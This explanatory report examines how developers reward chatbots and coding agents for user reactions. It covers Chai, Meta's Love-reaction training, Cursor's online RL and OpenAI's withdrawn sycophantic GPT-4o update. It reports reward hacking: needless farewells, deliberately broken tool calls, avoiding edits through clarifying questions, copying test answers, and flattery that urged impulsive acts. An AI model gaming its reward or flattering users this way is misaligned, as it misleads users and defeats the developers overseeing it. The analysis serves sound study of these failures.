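Meta's character team decided against using clicks as a direct reward, but did not publish a live test of such a reward. Other developers have published live tests of rewards based on users' reactions. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the product and compared what the groups did. Because the assignment was random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the version. The tests differ mainly in which reaction the developer rewarded.

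### An early test of rewarding engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels. For each message, it wrote four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The experiments measure the effect of choosing replies by score, without reinforcement learning, because the company did not train the chatbot on the scores.

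The reward models learned from users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply instead of generating a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The researchers assigned new users to one of these reward models or to none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to using no reward model.

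| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Chai Research considered 30-day retention its most important measure, but used conversation length as a faster substitute because retention takes a month to measure. In this experiment, choosing by conversation length would have meant picking the reward model with the smallest gain in retention. Retention differs by 12.6 points between the first two rows, about twice the combined uncertainty implied by the reported margins, so chance may explain part of the difference.

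Star ratings were less useful for training than users' behaviour. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the rare bad ratings carried most of the information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

The preprint still has placeholders for a few results, and the experiments cover only one round. Irvine and colleagues proposed alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations but left this for later work. They did not measure whether the people who kept coming back benefited from doing so.

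### Why Meta chose Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the policy itself on a user reaction. They worked on Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to attach a heart, called a Love reaction. Their paper appeared in June 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update whose reward had included thumbs-up clicks.

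They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, had a clear meaning and was associated with long-term satisfaction. To check for long-term satisfaction, they analysed which reactions predicted that a user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, adjusting for how many prompts and image requests the user sent on the first day. Love reactions had the strongest positive association with staying active, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one.

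This association may exist because people who already like the chatbot are more likely both to give Love reactions and to return. A chatbot that earns more Love reactions would therefore not necessarily keep more users.

Users left Love reactions on only about 0.1% of messages, so Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples in which the share with Love reactions was raised to 10%. They trained a reward model, P[Love], from Llama 3 8B to estimate the probability that a user would give an answer a Love reaction, given up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. They counted answers without a reaction as negative examples, although most users who like an answer don't click anything.

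P[Love] learned from single answers instead of pairs. To measure how much accuracy this loses, the researchers took Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt, so this experiment does not test the biases in users' clicks.

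### What a predicted 50% means

Adding so many positive examples inflates the reward model's predictions. The odds of a Love reaction are 1 to 999 in real conversations but 1 to 9 in the training set, which is 111 times higher. If the reward model fits its training set well and predicts a probability q, then

true odds = (q / (1 − q)) / 111.

A prediction of 50% means odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/111 and the true rate is about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 0.1%, and 90% to about 7.5%.

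This correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, but it can change which model has the higher average. Suppose one model's answers all score 10%, while nine in ten of another model's answers score 1% and the rest score 80%. The uncorrected averages are 10% and 8.9%, which favour the first model. The corrected averages are 0.10% and 0.36%, so the second model would receive more than three times as many Love reactions. Han and colleagues report average scores between 2.2% and 2.9%, more than twenty times the real rate, so these scores appear to be uncorrected.

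Even so, the average score predicted users' reactions well. The researchers scored ten models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and each model's average score correlated at 0.95 with its rate of Love reactions in earlier A/B tests. With only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

Meta had not trained any of these ten models directly to earn Love reactions. The correlation therefore supports using P[Love] to compare candidates like these before release, but it could weaken once a model is trained to raise the score. Han and colleagues also warn against relying on P[Love] alone, because it mainly measures positive tone and distinguishes poorly between true and false answers.

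### Training with three rewards

The policy was Llama 3 70B, and three reward models each scored answers to a separate set of prompts. A helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons scored answers to general instructions and reasoning problems. A safety model scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and P[Love] scored answers to prompts from real users. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 (about 9% of the total weight) in the "moderate" version and 0.3 (about 23%) in the "aggressive" one.

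Training used repeated rejection sampling with a KL penalty. The policy generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the best one, for about 10,000 steps. Because each step changes the model that generates the next four answers, the policy can keep moving toward whatever the reward model scores highly, as it can with PPO.

Separate prompt sets keep each reward model close to the data it was trained on, but an answer to a prompt in the Love set could earn a high reward just by being charming, because neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model scored it. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding Love only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

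They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million user prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change from baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
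| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% increase is convincing, but the moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain than its published p-value of 0.034 suggests. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may leave dozens of hearts. If this clustering made the variance 17% larger than the calculation assumes, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The variance would have to be about nine times larger for the aggressive version's gain to lose significance.

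*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) avoids this problem in its A/B tests. Its significance test repeatedly draws random samples of whole users instead of single events, so each person's reactions stay together.

### What users got along with the hearts

Han and colleagues say their method raises Love reactions while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their table shows losses in both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 points is easier to interpret. If two answers to the same prompt differ by that much, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one 56% of the time.

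Safety violations rose by about 13 per 1,000 test prompts with both the moderate weight (0.1) and the aggressive one (0.3). Users seldom love a refusal, even an appropriate one, and P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering such examples out of P[Love]'s training data helped only slightly, and the researchers then relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The most visible fault was saying goodbye needlessly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often end a pleasant conversation with a heart. The aggressive version learned to end conversations itself. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

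The paper's summary table lists visible reward hacking only for the aggressive version, but the moderate version had begun to change in the same way. Its share of answers containing "bye" nearly tripled, though it didn't repeat its farewells as the aggressive version did. Both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Farewells can directly explain only a small part of the gain in Love reactions. If an answer containing "bye" is twice as likely to receive a Love reaction, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall rate by about 2%, but the observed increase was 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and a separate sentiment classifier also rated the trained models' answers as more positive. Average length changed by no more than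 2%, so longer answers were not the cause.

Han and colleagues measure Love reactions per prompt, so ending conversations early could also raise the rate by reducing the number of prompts. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten prompts each and receive ten Love reactions in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot shortens each conversation to eight prompts and the total stays at ten reactions, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Counting Love reactions per user would avoid this problem. The researchers suspect that the farewells increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement.

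According to *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team later gave user signals only a supporting role in training its characters because the signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

### Rewarding code that people accept

Programmers' reactions may be better evidence of quality than hearts, because a programmer who accepts bad code usually has to fix it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two kinds of model on such reactions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and its Composer models are agents that carry out longer tasks.

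Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the Tab method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the policy learns to suggest nothing when a suggestion is less than 25% likely to be useful. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

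Cursor computes this reward directly from what the user did, without a learned reward model. The policy therefore can't exploit errors in a reward model's predictions, but the formula is still only a stand-in for what users want. Cursor's method also merges the inner and outer loops. The algorithm needs data from the current policy, so after each update, Cursor releases the new version, collects reactions and trains again. In 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab's volume of more than 400 million requests a day made this pace possible.

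The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and would benefit from seeing about 21 fewer unwanted ones. Cursor does not say whether these figures come from a randomised test.

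The acceptance rate can also rise while the tool helps users less. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports live tests of a separate model that filtered out suggestions users were unlikely to want. Users accepted a larger share of the remaining suggestions and cancelled fewer, but the tool completed a smaller share of their code.

### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor trains Composer with what it calls real-time reinforcement learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. So Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The process takes about five hours.

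In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post does not give confidence intervals, the number of users or the length of the test. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to Chai's chatbots, conversations became 3% shorter, even though the delay did not change the replies.

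This live training is a small part of how Cursor makes its agents. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger reinforcement learning run in simulated coding sessions. The training rewarded correctness, concise code and good engineering practice, and penalized faults such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished.

Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can only improve a model that is already good, since people would not use a bad one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, added that a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation, but only once with a real user. Methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task, therefore don't work directly. If the user rejects the only attempt,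 the developer can't easily tell whether the agent did badly or the task was very hard.

It is not publicly known whether Composer's live training uses a learned reward model. Jackson and colleagues mention a "reward function" and distilling user responses into rewards, which could mean a formula, a trained model or both. Recognising a dissatisfied message requires interpreting text, and a language model is the obvious choice for that. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when asked, saying only that live training looks for signs that the user was happy or sad.

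Cursor uses reward models somewhere. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, mentions smaller "Reward" and "Judge" models derived from Composer 2.5, but does not connect them with live training. In the outer loop the talk describes, staff use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and comments to help find weaknesses and create harder training tasks, so user feedback can shape a model without becoming its reward. The site ZenML summarises a discussion in which Cursor's team expressed interest in reward models that had access to what the user did after a suggestion and could be retrained often, but it presents this as an idea rather than Cursor's practice.

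### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues report two exploits that Composer learned during live training. In the first, it deliberately made broken tool calls, such as invalid requests to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls.

This encouraged broken calls because a discarded example has no effect on training, just as if it had earned 0. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so a broken call is the better choice. The 0 for showing nothing is useful in Tab's reward because showing nothing is sometimes best, but in Composer's it rewarded giving up. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures.

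In the second exploit, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. Cursor's staff saw in their monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen sharply, and they changed the reward. Meta's Love reward had the opposite effect and roughly halved the model's questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

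Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users who need working code will object. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture that.

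The two exploits give the argument only limited support. Users must have been unhappy with broken tool calls, but the training system discarded those examples. According to the post, the company discovered the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, not through complaints. User reactions expose cheating only if users notice the fault and react in a way the developer records, and if the reward counts that reaction against the model. They did not expose the problem with Meta's farewells because users sent hearts. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments approved of lies about bookings because they could not see that the booking had failed.

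Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. According to AI Engineer, Cursor found agents looking up answers to coding problems in a project's history or in online copies of public tests. Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access. But Cassano says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

Code has an advantage over conversation, because a program that crashes gives its user a clear reason to complain. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Until someone notices the flaw, the faulty code counts as an edit that lasted.

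### Testing the loop itself

An A/B test of one new model measures only that model's effect. To measure the effect of continual retraining, the developer has to keep retraining the model for one group of users while the other group's model stays fixed. *AIGQ* (2026) reports a ten-day test of this kind at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where a language model suggests searches on the homepage. The model's reward depends on how often people click its suggestions. Daily reinforcement learning updates consistently raised the click-through rate.

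This is direct evidence that frequent retraining can increase the measured reaction. In a thirty-day test from the same work, orders rose by 10.3% and the share of users who returned after seven days rose by 3.7%. That test evaluated the whole new system, so it does not show that daily updates improved retention. Search suggestions are also a simpler case than a chatbot because there is less room for them to flatter or mislead users.

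Results collected month by month are weaker evidence. *Echo* (2026) describes a code completion model that learns from the corrections developers make to its suggestions. More than 10,000 of Tencent Cloud's developers used the product daily, and the developers accepted more of its suggestions after this training. But acceptance could also rise over several months because developers get used to the tool, as CerealBar's players did.

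Some live tests measure something closer to lasting benefit. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports an A/B test of a Gemini model that Google had fine-tuned for its own engineers. The engineers accepted 4.5% more of the fine-tuned model's code blocks than of the standard model's, while the code survival rate rose by 16.8%. The apparent size of an improvement can therefore depend heavily on what the developer measures, although this test covered fine-tuning in general and did not isolate the effect of a reward based on user reactions.

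Frequent releases make long-term effects harder to study. If Cursor replaces a model every five hours, nobody uses one version for a month, so the company can't directly measure that version's effect on thirty-day retention or programmers' skills. It could still compare people who receive every update with people who stay on one version, but the second group would be left with an outdated model for months. Even that comparison would miss any outcome the company didn't measure. For example, tracking Love reactions and retention wouldn't show whether a warmer chatbot made people more trusting of false medical advice.

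A model that does well in a live test may also still have faults that users encounter. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes 14 candidates in four rounds of A/B tests. After the second round, the developers concluded that a model was not necessarily ready for release just because it matched the old system on existing benchmarks and showed no problems in the live test. They later added another benchmark.

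Testing many candidates also makes lucky results more likely. If 14 candidates are no better than the current model, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, the chance that at least one does is about 30%, assuming the tests are independent. Readers can allow for this when a developer reports how many candidates it tried, as Copilot's developers did. Meta published the results of three versions and removed the numbers from the graph showing the 0.95 correlation. In its post, Cursor gives one set of A/B results for Composer and does not say how many other tests it ran.

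## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

The best-documented failure of the outer loop is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in its A/B test. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier.

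The two posts give OpenAI's side. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and contradicts the company on one important point.

### How OpenAI was updating ChatGPT

OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on several rewards. The rewards reflected whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated or weighted each reward.

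Staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers made many candidate models, each trained in slightly different ways. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Staff came to call the winning version HH.

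The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released HH to all users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff monitored early use while users complained. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
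- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).
- **Friday 2 May:** OpenAI published its longer explanation.

### The proposed mechanism

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

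A new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same, because training optimizes the policy for the total reward. In this invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, and two separate training changes each raise the flattering answer's total by 0.2. The last column assumes a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that flatters half the time, as in the earlier flattery example.

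| Training | Flattering answer's total compared with the plain one's | How often the trained policy flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −0.3 | 5% |
| With either change | −0.1 | 27% |
| With both changes | +0.1 | 73% |

The flattering answer moves ahead of the plain one only when both changes are made together. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time could see the rise from 5% to 27% as an early warning only if they measured flattery.

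This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. The company called it an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI published no ablation, the standard check, in which researchers retrain the model with only one ingredient removed and compare the results. Covering every combination of the three changes would take eight versions of the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account. They report that teams that examined HH concluded its training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but they give no measurements either.

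### What each check found

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before a release, and only the expert testers raised any concern about HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
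| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported problem |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

The offline evaluations did not detect the fault because none of those required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for ordinary advice. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track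 progress than to stop releases.

The A/B test had a different weakness. Assuming OpenAI assigned users at random, the test could show that HH caused more approval than the version it replaced, but not that its answers were better. Like the test, the new reward treated approval as a sign of quality, so if flattery increased approval, the test would favour the same fault that training had encouraged. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. Meta's live test of its V12 character chatbot, by contrast, could expose a problem because it measured users' engagement, while the main reward came from annotators' judgements.

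OpenAI's test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but flattery can raise both. The worst cases would have been too rare to change an average. At the rate of severe reality distortion researchers later found in Claude conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would include only about eight cases.

It is less clear why people in the test liked a model that drew so many complaints within two days of its release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, so the average user may have gone on liking it. People in the test also saw only their own conversations, whereas after the release users could compare answers online and value the praise less once they saw that everyone got it.

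In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with harms that build up slowly, but users complained about this update within days. HH had also done well on whether users came back daily, so a longer test of the same behaviour might have favoured it too.

### Why the testers' unease did not stop the release

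The sources disagree about what the expert testers noticed. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI released the model even though its staff had identified the fault.

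The testers' impression conflicted with several favourable measurements. They had no sycophancy score to support it, and OpenAI did not yet treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

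The decision whether to release HH was harder at the time than it seems in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most candidates, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence. A sycophancy test would have shown whether the change they sensed was large.

### The system prompt, memory and earlier updates

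The system prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the April update, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI first changed the prompt to reduce the harm quickly, then withdrew the model as well. It later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the older model it brought back, according to the same document, so any improvement after the rollback could have come from the older model, its adjusted prompt or both.

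Another possible factor is ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations and can give it more of the user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison had suspected memory before the post appeared. Running the same model on the same prompts with memory on and off would test this directly, but OpenAI did not publish that comparison.

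Some of the sycophancy predated the April update. In a post on 27 April, quoted by 9to5Mac, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. These included GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why GG was sycophantic.

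User approval may still have influenced GG, because OpenAI was already training on other user signals. OpenAI's first post describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as normal practice, but its second describes the reward based on those clicks as an addition. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers shown side by side, a comparison that ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", according to passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The April reward may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency to please users.

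The incident shows that a developer can reward a model for users' clicks, run four kinds of checks and still release a version that it has to withdraw within days. It is weaker evidence that the clicks were the cause, since several parts of the training changed together. It also isn't enough to estimate how often updates fail. If HH was one of the five updates OpenAI counted, and we treat them as independent trials, one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. There may also have been more than one failure, because GG remained in service despite Altman's criticism. HH's flattery was blatant enough for users to mock, but a smaller increase in flattery might have passed the same checks and stayed in the product.

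### What OpenAI changed

In its second post, OpenAI promised to:

- make faults such as hallucination, deception and problems of personality grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to expert testers
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

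OpenAI published its clearest follow-up with GPT-5 in August 2025. In training, it had graded the sycophancy of answers to conversations resembling real use and used the grade as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

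The live figures are stronger evidence than the test scores. If OpenAI used similar grades for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy the grader, and the test could overstate the improvement. The live figures came from random samples of real answers, although they too depend on how OpenAI defined sycophancy. OpenAI gives only relative changes, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4o in service that summer, so the figures do not show how sycophantic HH had been.

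OpenAI has published much less about how it now weights user feedback. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no weights. It still used user signals in GPT-5, which included a router that chose which model should answer. OpenAI continually trained the router on several signals, including users' preferences between answers and their decisions to switch models. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by ziyunli, engineers also kept using such signals in later updates because GPT-4o was popular, although some staff had warned earlier that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

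There is better evidence that the release checks became broader. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced new evaluations, including one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. With GPT-5.1, it made emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania part of its standard safety review before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI had also reviewed answers during online experiments for problems with self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and found no increase. Reviewing live answers for harm can catch faults that users approve of, which counting their clicks cannot do.

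Some later release rules deal with risks other than sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it widely. The seven main findings in the card's overview cover topics such as cyberattacks, resistance to misuse and agent monitoring, but include no sycophancy result.

### Independent tests and pressure from users

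Outside researchers had little chance to test HH. Neowin (2025) reported that on release day it was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API developers use to run automated tests. The developer Tim Duffy created the sycophancy benchmark syco-bench around the time of the rollback, according to VentureBeat, but by then OpenAI was removing the model.

In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These independent tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer for vulnerable people, but they did not measure everyday flattery.

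Sycophancy scores vary by model and question. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when someone disputed them. On one question, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini models scored 0.97 and 0.83 for sycophancy, while its reasoning model o3 scored 0. On another, nano and mini both scored 1, while the full-sized GPT-4.1 scored 0.29. A model can keep its answer to a disputed physics question and still praise a bad business plan, so a single sycophancy score may not capture the fault that users noticed in April.

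*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a 2026 Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the journalist's own five informal tests suggested otherwise.

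When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that the new model was colder and had lost the rapport they had built up, and Altman quickly restored GPT-4o for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI promised a version of ChatGPT that could have more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. These users may have preferred a warm chatbot all along, or months with GPT-4o may have made them want one.

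Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in that same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it each day.

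## Whose conversations are used, who reads them and what the rules say

Users' clicks are a poor way to find sycophancy because flattery pleases the people who click. A developer can instead pay someone else to read the conversation. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors doing this, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media based on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

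### Project Lily

The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, and they sometimes read whole conversations. The documents describe efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's reporting, says that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emoji, flattery and "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write that it found some information, but not that it enjoys something "as a chef" or knows what an experience is like.

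Reviewers don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so they can catch sycophancy such as gushing praise for a bad poem but may miss it when a chatbot calmly agrees with a false belief. When the chatbot in the earlier example confirmed Maria's retirement sums, a reviewer would have had to think about inflation to realise that it was only telling her what she wanted to hear.

Project Lily's reviewers reportedly earned more than $50 an hour. One called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI trains a reward model on the ratings. It could also use them to test new models or find weaknesses. If it does train a reward model on them, changing rules would be a problem, because a reply rated friendly one month might be rated sycophantic the next. Meta's character team avoided such contradictions by keeping its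 guidelines almost unchanged.

### How much reviewers can see

Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information from conversations before reviewers receive them. It did the same with the customer prompts it used to train InstructGPT. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through, especially in short conversations, according to Tech Times UK.

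OpenAI removes these details with a model called Privacy Filter, according to Constantin (2026), *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context, which may be why short conversations are a problem. It also says the filter is not "an anonymization tool", according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*. Even a very accurate filter would miss many details at this scale. If a million conversations each contained one name and the filter removed 99% of the names, 10,000 would remain.

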